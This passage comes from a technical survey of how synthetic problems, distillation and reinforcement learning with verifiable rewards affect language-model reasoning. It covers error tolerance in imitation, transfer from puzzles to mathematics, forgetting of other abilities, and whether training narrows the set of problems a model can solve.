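A well-formed solution to the wrong problem was worse than no solution, while an unreadable opening did almost no harm as long as its numbers and names came from the problem. This limits the behavioural hypothesis, since these models learned nothing useful about long problems from good form alone. The two experiments are still compatible. Yu and colleagues' student models had already learned a good deal of mathematics and had to learn how to use it, whereas these models, with 124 million parameters, had to learn everything from the traces.

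### Why imitation tolerates errors that reinforcement learning does not

Suppose a teacher solves the primes problem but counts 1 as a prime and answers 78. The 1 is a bad target for a student that imitates this trace. Most of the trace is still good to learn from, because 2, 3 and 5 are the right numbers to list next and 78 is the correct sum of the numbers listed.

In RLVR with 78 as the answer key, the same mistake determines whether the entire rollout gets a positive or negative advantage. The model wrote the rollouts itself, so they contain no new method for it to imitate, and the only information the training adds is false. This fits the finding that a model learned no more from RLVR with thoroughly wrong labels than from a reward for format.

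Errors in a varied set of traces tend to differ. One trace may start a product at the wrong number and another may drop a minus sign, but nearly all of them define variables and work in steps. The student therefore sees many examples of these habits and few of any single error. If the teacher made the same mistake every time, such as counting 1 as a prime, the student would learn that mistake too.

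Reinforcement learning can also make a rewarded error more common during training. In ordinary distillation, the traces are fixed before training starts, so the student can't add errors to them.

Yu and colleagues compared training on right and wrong traces with the usual loss, −log p, and a simpler one, −p. The average gap between right and wrong traces was about one point with either loss. Compared with −p, −log p multiplies each token's gradient by 1/p, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets 100 times the gradient. If wrong tokens were doing serious harm, switching to −p should therefore have helped most on wrong traces.

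When trained on long traces, averaging about 9,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 46.4 with the usual loss and only 17.0 with −p. Yu and colleagues suggest that the unlikely tokens in such traces include those where the teacher expresses doubt about a result or tries another approach. If so, a developer who gives unlikely tokens less weight to guard against errors could lose the part of the trace most useful to the student.

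### When the model is its own teacher

A model trained on its own solutions has no better reasoning to imitate. New information can come only from the choice of which solutions to keep, so filtering should matter more. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) tested this with Qwen3 models that had already learned to reason. They used questions from the OpenThoughts collection but not the answers. Each model wrote up to eight solutions per question and judged them itself, without tools or an outside model.

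Each solution had to pass separate checks for cycle consistency (roughly, whether it fits the question), factual accuracy and correctness. In the strictest setting, the model ran each check five times, and a single rejection eliminated the solution. The model then trained on the remaining solutions.

Lee and Liang report total gains of 16.7 points in mathematics, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in programming for the 4-billion-parameter model. The mathematics total adds the gains on two competition tests, 10.0 points on AIME 2026 and 6.7 on HMMT, so the average gain was about 8.4 points. The science and programming totals also cover two tests each and probably need to be halved to give the average gain. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had smaller and less consistent gains.

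Filtering helped most clearly in programming, where training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse on both test sets, while training on the accepted ones improved it. When the model wrote only a few solutions per question, however, repeated checks could leave too little to train on. Unfiltered training isn't always harmful. Lee and Liang cite an earlier method that improved programming with a model's raw output. Theory predicts that repeated rounds of training would pull the model towards its own biases.

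On-policy distillation doesn't need correct answers either, so the developer mainly has to choose good questions. *Ask to Distill* (2026) trains a model to write these questions, much as self-play methods train a problem setter.

### Right answers with faulty steps

The experiments so far measure a student almost entirely by its final answers. The steps also matter if people read the traces or another model trains on them. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) distilled a DeepSeek-V3.2 teacher into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, using about 20,000 traces with correct answers to medical exam questions. They then had another language model, Kimi-K2.6, check each step of the student's reasoning separately for factual errors.

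| | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| The same, on 784 questions answered correctly both times | 22.1% | 37.5% |

The last row matters most for developers who filter by final answer, because all of its traces would pass. In one case, the student chose the right option before and after training, but afterwards it confused an impaired ability to dilute with an impaired ability to concentrate. The teacher's steps were wrong only 17.3% of the time, so the student didn't simply copy its errors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. Checking multiple-choice answers does little to correct this, since a model can make a false statement about one disease and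 still choose the right diagnosis.

The exact error rates depend on the judge, and the increase was as small as 7.7 points when other language models judged the steps. Two clinical experts reviewed 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and each found an increase of about 13 points, so the direction is well supported. Some of the increase came from the 4.3% of training traces for which the teacher had been given the correct option in advance. Without these traces, the increase on a sample of 500 questions fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points.

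The effect is not universal. It was smaller in Qwen3 students with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A weaker student, Mistral-7B, made fewer faulty steps after distillation, and its error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. This is presumably because it had more basic knowledge to learn. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations, the error rate hardly changed.

When a generator produces the math problems, a program can check the steps without relying on a judge. For each iGSM problem, Puduppully and colleagues know which quantities every step should use. Suppose a step should add a manatee's 21 salivary glands to its 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), and there are also 21 manatees. A model that replaces the number of glands with the number of manatees gets the right total from the wrong quantity. The checker rejects that trace even though the arithmetic is correct.

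They applied this test to the model that had trained only on correct traces. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, well beyond anything in its training, 31.6% did. Nearly half of those invalid traces were garbled and wouldn't fool a careful reader. The others, which accompanied about 16% of the correct answers, had no errors in form or arithmetic, and their mistakes could be found only by comparing them with the problem.

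These models are tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence about current reasoning models. The pattern is still a concern for training sets, because developers most want new traces for the hardest problems. A final-answer filter would keep all of these traces. According to the wrong-trace experiments, a student might still learn to solve problems from them, but its explanations could be no more reliable than the ones it studied.

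## Whether skills learned on synthetic problems carry over

Training a model to sort numbers or solve Sudoku is worthwhile only if the skills transfer to other kinds of tasks. They often do, especially from logic puzzles to mathematics, but some of the largest reported gains are partly due to something other than transfer.

### What can spoil a transfer test

To test transfer, researchers train a model on one kind of problem and compare its scores on another kind before and after. A higher score is not always evidence of better reasoning, because the training data may have included problems like those in the test. For example, *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Enigmata, a 2025 suite of 36 puzzle types, also trained on mathematics, so the puzzles may not be responsible for the gains in mathematics. Test questions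 can also leak into a model's original training data, as they probably did with Qwen2.5 and MATH-500.

A model may also have learned only how to format its answers. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested for this by rewarding models for putting any answer, right or wrong, between the required tags. They then tested the models on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

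| Model | Before training | After training on format only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, about 4 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Without this control, the Qwen2.5 result would look like a new ability.

The prompt template can greatly affect how well a skill appears to carry over. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on knights-and-knaves puzzles using one template. The model scored 73.2% on MATH-500 when tested with that template, but 1.8% with Qwen's own template.

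Finally, the test itself may be faulty. The August 2026 version of *Reasoning Core* reports an audit of other collections that confirmed serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks. One scorer gave full marks to any answer that wasn't blank.

### Transfer between puzzles, mathematics and code

Stojanovski and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, each on one category of Reasoning Gym, and tested them on other categories. Dashes mark combinations they did not report.

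| Tested on | Before training | Trained on algorithms | Trained on games | Trained on logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% | 45.6% | – |
| Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% | 6.8% | – |
| Cognition | 11.6% | – | 24.7% | 24.9% |
| Graphs | 19.8% | – | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| ARC (visual patterns written as text) | 6.5% | – | 4.3% | – |

Training on algorithms raised algebra scores by 29.1 percentage points and geometry scores by 22.3. The algebra score more than doubled, and the geometry score rose 28-fold, but only because it started near zero.

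Some of this improvement probably comes from better formatting. The training reward included a bonus for correct format, and there was no format-only control. The same model scored 48.5% on MATH before training, so lack of knowledge can hardly be the only reason it scored 0.8% on geometry. The games result is also suspicious, because algebra scores rose by 21.8 points even though rewards levelled off early in training.

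Stojanovski and colleagues also trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on Reasoning Gym's mathematical categories and tested them on established benchmarks. On GSM8K, both gained 0.5 points, less than the standard error. On MATH, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points and the Llama model 1.1. The GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples, which show a model how to answer, while the MATH prompts included none. Part of the Qwen model's gain on MATH may therefore come from learning the answer format.

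Li and colleagues trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles, on logic-grid puzzles, or on both. These are the results for the instruction-tuned version of their 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training puzzles | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Countdown | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 13.3% | 24.4% | 82.9% | 62.8% |
| Knights and knaves | 73.2% | 23.3% | 34.0% | 74.4% | 62.8% |
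| Logic grids | 69.4% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 70.7% | 63.8% |
| Both | 72.4% | 23.3% | 30.3% | 80.5% | 62.0% |

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised scores on all three mathematics tests, though the gain on AIME was only three questions. Training on logic grids did not help, and the score on Countdown rose at first and then fell sharply, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the puzzles' fixed format.

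The effect on coding was inconsistent. Training on either kind of puzzle alone lowered the HumanEval score, and training on both reversed most of the drop. In the base version of the model, knights-and-knaves training lowered the score from 70.1% to 60.4%, but training on both kinds raised it to 78.7%.

Similarity in subject matter did not reliably predict transfer. The instruction-tuned model solved 99.1% of knights-and-knaves puzzles after training on them, but its score on ZebraLogic, another set of logic puzzles, fell from 31.5% to 17.9%. The base model's ZebraLogic score rose from 0.3% to between 21% and 35% after training on almost anything, including programming, probably because it had previously failed to present its answers properly.

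### Puzzle training without mathematics

Maniparambil and colleagues ran the cleanest test of transfer from puzzles to mathematics. They started with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had undergone instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning. The model had already learned some mathematics, but they trained it only on four types of grid puzzle. One is Bridges, in which the solver joins islands with the stated number of bridges.

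The model could not solve any of the puzzles at first, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward. Training therefore began with distillation on traces from a DeepSeek reasoning model that ended in a correct solution. The next stage used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits changes in the probability of whole responses instead of single tokens. One copy of the model received the ordinary reward, and another received that reward plus a bonus for novelty.

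| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| After distillation | 2.7% | 23% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| After reinforcement learning with novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

OlymMATH-Hard contains 100 olympiad-level problems. With 32 attempts at each, the final model solved 36 of them at least once, up from 16.

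This is good evidence that training on puzzles can improve a model's mathematics, but it doesn't show that the puzzles themselves caused the improvement. On AIME 2025, nearly all of the gain came from distillation. The DeepSeek model's traces contain a general way of reasoning at length as well as methods for solving puzzles, and the experiment did not compare them with its traces on another subject.

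The gains from reinforcement learning are also less certain than the pass@32 scores suggest. Out of 3,200 attempts per model on OlymMATH-Hard, 86 were correct after distillation, 91 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 104 with the novelty bonus. Correct answers were spread over more problems but were not much more common. Both reinforcement learning runs solved the same 20 problems, while 16 others were solved only with the bonus and nine only without it. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to nine would occur about 23% of the time. Maniparambil and colleagues also report the novelty run's results from the training step where its mathematics results were best, which favours it.

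Earlier studies had weaker controls. Enigmata included mathematics in its training data. Logic-RL, another 2025 project, trained only on puzzles, but mainly measured pass@1 on tests no harder than AIME 2024. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that a higher pass@1 doesn't show whether a model can solve new problems or just solves familiar ones more reliably. Their own result has the opposite limitation, since the improvement is hardly noticeable when their model gets only one attempt at each OlymMATH-Hard question.

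### The reasoning steps that training suppressed

To see what had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues trained a small model to label each passage of a reasoning trace with one of nine functions, such as planning, computing or checking. The table gives averages per trace on OlymMATH-Hard. The last column shows the longest unbroken run of passages that set up notation, compute or check.

| Stage | Tentative hypotheses | Backtracking | Longest run |
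|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| After distillation | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.2 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| After reinforcement learning with novelty bonus | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

Distillation taught the model to propose hypotheses and backtrack, which it then also did in mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it calculate and check for longer, but largely stopped it from proposing hypotheses and backtracking. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once the model usually chose the right approach to a puzzle, considering alternatives rarely changed the outcome. On hard mathematics problems, the first approach is more often wrong.

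The novelty bonus favors correct solutions that the distilled model would have been unlikely to produce. Wrong answers get no bonus. For each correct rollout, the training program averages −log p over the 100 tokens with the lowest probability p under the distilled model. It then calculates how many standard deviations this average is above or below those of the other correct rollouts for the same puzzle, and limits the result to between −2 and 2. The program adds a tenth of that number to the reward, so the bonus can raise or lower the reward by at most 0.2.

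The bonus restored much of the lost behaviour, but there is little evidence that this is why the model solved more problems. On the 16 problems that only the novelty model solved, sequences combining hypotheses and backtracking were more common in successful attempts (three of 24) than in failures (eight of 488), but most successes did not include them.

### Learning to combine facts

Kabra and colleagues tested whether skills learned on invented facts transfer to real ones. Their main generator, PhantomWiki, produces an article about each of 25 fictional people, along with questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" To answer, the model has to find the birdwatcher, then the friend, then the nephew, each in a different article. All of the articles are in the prompt.

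They trained small models on 10,000 such questions and tested them on five sets of questions about real or rewritten Wikipedia material, again with the necessary text in the prompt. F1 scores for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose by 56% to 131% in relative terms. Leaked facts can't easily explain the gains, because the training worlds were fictional and scores also rose on questions rewritten to remove facts the model might have memorised.

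The reasoning itself also seems to have improved. Some tests include the correct answer to each intermediate step, and these answers appeared more often in the model's traces as training went on. The reward depended only on the final answer. The tests measure how well a model combines given facts, not how well it recalls facts.

Learning the format accounts for little of the smallest model's improvement on HotpotQA. The model scored 0.48 after reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems and 0.38 after training on format alone. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.67 and 0.64 in the same two conditions, up from 0.59 before training, so format may account for most of its gain. Kabra and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 gains entirely to reasoning, which seems too strong for the larger model.

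Training on real questions still worked better than training on synthetic ones. But developers can generate as many synthetic questions as they need at almost no cost, and scores were still rising when the 10,000 synthetic questions ran out.

### More expressive logic

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* examines which features of logic problems help the skills learned on them carry over to other tasks. Each problem lists facts and rules, and the model must choose which of four conclusions follows from them. In the simplest version, every rule has the form "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal". More expressive versions add "and", "not", "or" and finally "for all", as in "anyone who is a cat is a mammal".

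The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which averaged 49.4% on eight math and science tests before training. In each version, training continued until the model solved 90% of new logic problems of the same kind. The table shows the results for proofs up to 12 steps deep, except in the simplest version, which used proofs up to 16 steps deep because 12 was too easy.

| Logic | Gain on the eight tests | Training steps |
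|---|---|---|
| "If-then" only | +0.5 points | 12 |
| With "and" | +2.0 | 24 |
| With "not" | +2.3 | 34 |
| With "or" | +4.9 | 102 |
| With "for all" | +8.1 | about 280, from the fitted curve |

The most expressive logic led to the largest gain, but it took more than 20 times as much training as the simplest. A second comparison therefore used models trained for roughly 100 training steps each. The gain was 2.3 points for the simplest logic, with proofs up to 96 steps deep, and 6.3 points for the most expressive, with proofs up to eight steps deep. About half of the original difference remained. The amount of computation still differed somewhat, because the model writes longer answers to harder problems.

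In control runs with the most expressive logic, a reward for format alone left the average score unchanged at 49.4%, and random rewards lowered it to 48.1%. Correct rewards raised it to 55.7%, so the gain can't come from format or from a general effect of reinforcement learning on Qwen models. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount.

Another comparison used 3-SAT, a standard puzzle that asks whether a set of conditions built from "and", "or" and "not" can all be true. After 105 steps, the model averaged 54.1%, close to the 54.3% for logic with "or" after 102 steps. Two quite different kinds of problem with similar logic therefore gave similar results, which supports expressiveness as a useful predictor. However, expressiveness may help partly by making the model reason for longer. The model's answers grew from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens during training with "for all",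 and no experiment separated the effect of expressiveness from that of longer reasoning.

### Why program-written solutions transfer poorly

Many generators can write a full solution as well as an answer, so a developer could train the model to imitate the solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* and Kabra and colleagues both tried this.

| Model and test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
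|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, new logic problems | 34.4% | 97.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, the eight other tests | 49.4% | 24.1% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, new arithmetic word problems | 13.5% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, HotpotQA (F1) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

In both cases, models trained by imitation learned the training task well, but the skill did not transfer. In the logic experiment, imitation also made the model much worse at other tasks, and its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 21.7% to 2.5%.

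This looks inconsistent with the puzzle study, in which distillation greatly improved performance in mathematics. The kind of trace used for training probably matters. A program-written proof contains only the steps that turned out to be needed. After imitating such proofs, the 4-billion-parameter model made an average of 6.6 statements per correct answer, compared with 50.5 after reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek traces include trying ideas and abandoning them, which is useful in mathematics as well as in puzzles. The starting models also differed, and Qwen3 already had reasoning habits that imitation could weaken.

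Including the search in the solution is not enough, though. For *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler had programs write out every step of a search for the shortest path through a graph. Training on these traces was consistently less effective than training on the answer alone, even after they shortened the traces. They suggest that a model may benefit more from learning to recognize a problem's overall structure than from copying an algorithm's bookkeeping.

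### Procedural problems earlier in training

*Reasoning Core* also explores using procedural problems before reinforcement learning. Its March 2026 version describes experiments that mixed them into the initial training of a 56-million-parameter model and the instruction tuning of a 68-million-parameter one. Both experiments combined half a billion tokens of ordinary data with varying amounts of procedural data.

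Models trained with added procedural data assigned higher probability to correct answers on a set of reasoning tests and predicted ordinary text slightly better. The best amount was about 250 million tokens, or a third of the total. These models also trained on more tokens overall, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra training. The models were too small for accuracy to be informative, and the experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

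The August version fixes the amount of training by replacing 20% of the ordinary data instead of adding to it. It also uses larger models and compares four procedural collections. For a 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| Procedural data | DROP (F1) | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| *Reasoning Core* | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
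| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 |

*Reasoning Core* is the only collection that improved all four scores, but three of its gains are below two points. The large gain is on DROP, which asks for short answers to questions about a passage, often involving counting or arithmetic. Since the procedural problems also have short answers, some of that gain may come from practice with the format. The other three collections all lowered the BBH score, so a large supply of problems with correct answers doesn't guarantee transfer.

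### Which features predict transfer

Among the factors that may help skills carry over, variety in the training problems has the broadest support. Zeng and colleagues found that more training environments led to better results on unseen ones, and *Reasoning Core* offers similar evidence from supervised training. It selected the 50 Reasoning Gym tasks that had individually scored best on a development test. Compared with training on the full collection, training on these 50 improved results on LogiQA but worsened most others.

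*LogicPuzzleRL* (Wong, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which is often cited on this point, provides weaker evidence than its average scores suggest. Wong, Deng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on seven types of puzzle, separately and together, and tested it on seven mathematics benchmarks. Training on all seven types raised the average score from 44.5% to 48.2%. Training on a single type gave averages between 44.0%, for zebra puzzles, and 46.8%. Almost all of the gain from combined training came from the three smallest benchmarks. Scores on the four larger ones changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points.

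Expressive logic is a more specific predictor of transfer, though the evidence comes mainly from one set of experiments. Shared sub-skills are harder to use for prediction because researchers tend to identify them after seeing the gain. For example, PhantomWiki and HotpotQA plausibly share the skill of following a chain of relations through several articles. But training on arithmetic word problems and knights-and-knaves puzzles also improved HotpotQA scores, so the shared skill may be as general as keeping track of intermediate results.

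Transfer is smaller when a test depends more on knowledge. In the longest training run with "for all" logic, the score on AIME 2024 rose by 22.1 points, compared with 5.6 points on GPQA Diamond, which requires graduate-level science, and 3.5 on Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems. Logic problems contain no chemistry or physics, though they can teach a model to use what it knows more carefully.

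Transfer was also weak or absent for visual patterns written as text, and unreliable for programming. In *Reasoning Core*'s supervised experiments, grid and board puzzles were among the least useful training tasks. Much of their harm to ordinary language ability came from their long descriptions, but Sudoku was still a poor choice for reasoning after accounting for length. Maniparambil and colleagues got good results from grid puzzles with a different method, so the type of puzzle alone doesn't determine how useful it is for training.

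The value of a task also depends on the model. *Reasoning Core* ranked individual SynLogic tasks by their usefulness to different models. The rankings for two models from the same family put 94% of task pairs in the same order. For models from different families, the figure was only about 35%, below the 50% expected by chance. A small model used to test generators should therefore come from the same family as the model to be trained.

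## What narrow training costs in other abilities

Training on puzzles or mathematics can improve other kinds of reasoning but also make a model worse in some respects. The model may lose earlier abilities, such as following instructions or counting the objects in a picture. It may become more reliable on familiar problems but stop solving others that it used to get right occasionally. Because almost every training problem has an answer, it may also begin to invent answers to questions that have none.

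### Forgetting after training on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. Models trained by reinforcement learning generally kept their other abilities, while those trained by imitation often lost some. Because these models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, training three copies of the 14-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The first copy learned by GRPO, guided only by the final answers. The second imitated correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, including its long reasoning traces, and the third imitated correct solutions that the same teacher produced with its thinking mode switched off.

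| Average score | Before training | Imitating long traces | Imitating non-thinking solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

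The clearest loss was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The score fell from 69.2 to about 42 after either kind of imitation, but was 70.0 after reinforcement learning. Other scores partly measure whether the model answers in the expected form. On HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no judgements about invented claims, the model that had imitated long traces scored 2.3, far below chance. The gains in other reasoning depend heavily on one planning test, where all three methods raised the score from 10.7 to at least 65. Without that test, the average was 36.6 before training, 37.5 after imitating long traces and 46.2 after reinforcement learning.

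The result agrees with the logic experiment in which imitating program-written proofs halved a model's scores on other tests. It doesn't show that all imitation is harmful, because each version used only one recipe and one teacher.

Huan and colleagues also measured how much training had changed the model's token rankings. They checked how the original model would have ranked the tokens each trained model wrote. The average shift was 0.98 places after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after imitating non-thinking solutions. When asked to write a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement learning produced 14 tokens with a changed rank, while a model trained by imitation produced 158. Many of those were "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a hard calculation but not in an email.

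Measurements of the models' internal states are less informative. On tasks that need little reasoning, these states shifted by 36.9 units after reinforcement learning, 38.2 after imitating long traces and 113.7 after imitating non-thinking solutions. The first two shifts are almost equal, even though one model improved on these tasks and the other lost more than half its score.

### When reinforcement learning causes forgetting

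Reinforcement learning has caused larger losses in models that process images. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 vision-language model on visual reasoning problems alone, without a KL penalty. Its score for outlining objects in pictures fell from 65.1 to 57.6. They describe this as significant forgetting, but the only other decline among their nine tests was in text recognition, from 39.5 to 38.6. The other seven scores rose, including the one for answering blind people's questions about their photographs (from 50.8 to 62.5).

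Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, found much larger losses in some vision-language models, but only small ones in text-only models. They trained each model on a single task and recorded the largest relative drop on any other test. These are some of their runs:

| Model and training task | Score on the task | Largest drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Text, 1.5 billion parameters: multiplying two numbers | 74.0 → 80.0 | 0.9% |
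| Text, 0.5 billion: medical terms and categories | 40.0 → 80.0 | 6.2% |
| Text, 3 billion: medical terms and categories | 25.0 → 52.8 | 7.2% |
| Vision, 4 billion: finding a path on a grid | 27.6 → 93.4 | 1.2% |
| Vision, 2 billion: finding a path on a grid | 3.5 → 70.8 | 40.5% |
| Vision, 2 billion: questions about medical images | 49.4 → 99.8 | 67.4% |

The 7.2% drop was the largest in any ordinary text-only run, and average scores hardly changed. In the worst vision run, accuracy at counting objects fell from 82.5% to 26.9%. The model still wrote fluent, well-organised reasoning, but it described objects that were not in the picture or stopped checking its count.

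These results largely reconcile the two earlier studies, since Huan and colleagues tested text models and Phan and colleagues tested vision-language models. They don't prove that images are the cause, because the text and vision runs also differed in model and task. Training settings also matter. With weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, the largest drop in the medical-image run was 31.4% instead of 67.4%.

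Kumar and colleagues warn that an average can hide the collapse of a single ability. In one run on visual puzzles, the average fell by only 0.7% while document reading fell by 24.8%. In their most dramatic example, however, all ten scores fell, by about 36% on average, so the average did not hide the loss.

They suggest that forgetting is worse when a model starts with little skill at the new task, or when it can memorise answers instead of working them out. The evidence for the first part is a correlation of 0.395 across nine combinations of task and model size, which could easily be chance. Results on the grid task also count against a simple version of the explanation, because the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models started with nearly the same accuracy but had largest drops of 1.2% and 15.0%.

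Some apparent forgetting comes from a change in how a model answers. On a test that asks a model to point to an item on a screen, several of the trained models began to reason step by step and reached the length limit before answering. One model's score fell by 22 points, and 22% of its answers had reached the limit, so the cutoff could explain nearly the whole loss. For some other models, the loss was about twice the share of answers cut short.

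The multiplication run is the most reassuring for developers of synthetic text problems, since the largest drop in other abilities was under 1% even after 5,376 training steps. Synthetic problems can still do harm if they contradict what the model already knows. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic in which the usual symbols stood for different operations, its score on ordinary word problems fell from 25.5 to 13.8.

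### Agents moved between environments

An agent can learn habits that suit one environment and fail in another. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and BabyAI, a small grid world. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model gained about 41 points in its training environment and 3.4 in the others, while the 3-billion-parameter model gained about 51 and 3.3.

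Within an environment, skills carried over from easy tasks to hard ones. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. When agents were trained in one environment and tested in another, 28 of the 40 scores rose and 12 fell. For example, practice with the search engine helped with shopping because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request.

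The 7-billion-parameter model had the largest loss: its shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on this list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's shopping score from 15.3 to 28.4, while lowering its household score from 13.2 to 4.5.

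### Whether training narrows the range of problems a model can solve

A model can become more accurate while solving fewer different problems. Suppose it solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve the first problem and have a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model could solve only the first. Pass@128 therefore falls from 96% to 50%.

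*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made this pattern central to a dispute. It compared models before and after RLVR across several model families, sizes and training algorithms, and concluded that the original models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Training made the successful ones more common, but the trained models could no longer solve some problems that the originals sometimes solved. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) ran the same test on two small Qwen2.5 models and also found that RLVR raised accuracy without improving pass@k at large k.

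The trained model's higher pass@1 helps someone who asks a question once, but someone who has a checker and can run hundreds of attempts may be better off with the original model. A high pass@k can also include lucky guesses, so it doesn't prove that the original model had a sound method for each problem.

The main replies come from studies of longer training and of harder or less familiar tasks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites ProRL, which found that prolonged training helped models solve a wider range of synthetic reasoning problems, and other work in which models developed new strategies on extremely hard tasks. Similarly, in the Lean experiment by Bailey and colleagues, training on newly written theorems led to proofs that ordinary reinforcement learning had never found.

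Nguyen and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to primacy bias, a model's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. They demonstrated it with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In its initial training, the rarest digit appeared about one-sixteenth as often as the most common. Reinforcement learning then reduced this network's coverage, but not that of a network that started with random parameters. Training mainly on rare digits helped at first, but eventually made the network forget common ones.

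They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on easy problems, hard problems or a mixture, excluding any that the model still could not solve after training. The table gives pass@128 after 512 steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full mixture | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

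Training on hard problems preserved the model's other abilities better than training on easy ones, but there is little evidence here that it improved them. The gain of 0.2 points on MATH-500 is one problem out of 500, and the gain of 1.1 points on OlympiadBench is about seven out of 674. The loss of about five points on Minerva after training on easy or mixed problems is larger.

Longer training on hard problems, up to 2,048 steps, lowered overall pass@128 but kept raising it on problems the original model had never solved. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve easier ones. On a test that the original model mostly passes, the forgetting outweighs the gains. On unfamiliar puzzles there is less to forget, which would explain why ProRL found improvement where others found decline. The explanation fits both sets of results,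 but Nguyen and colleagues used only one small model in their main training experiment.

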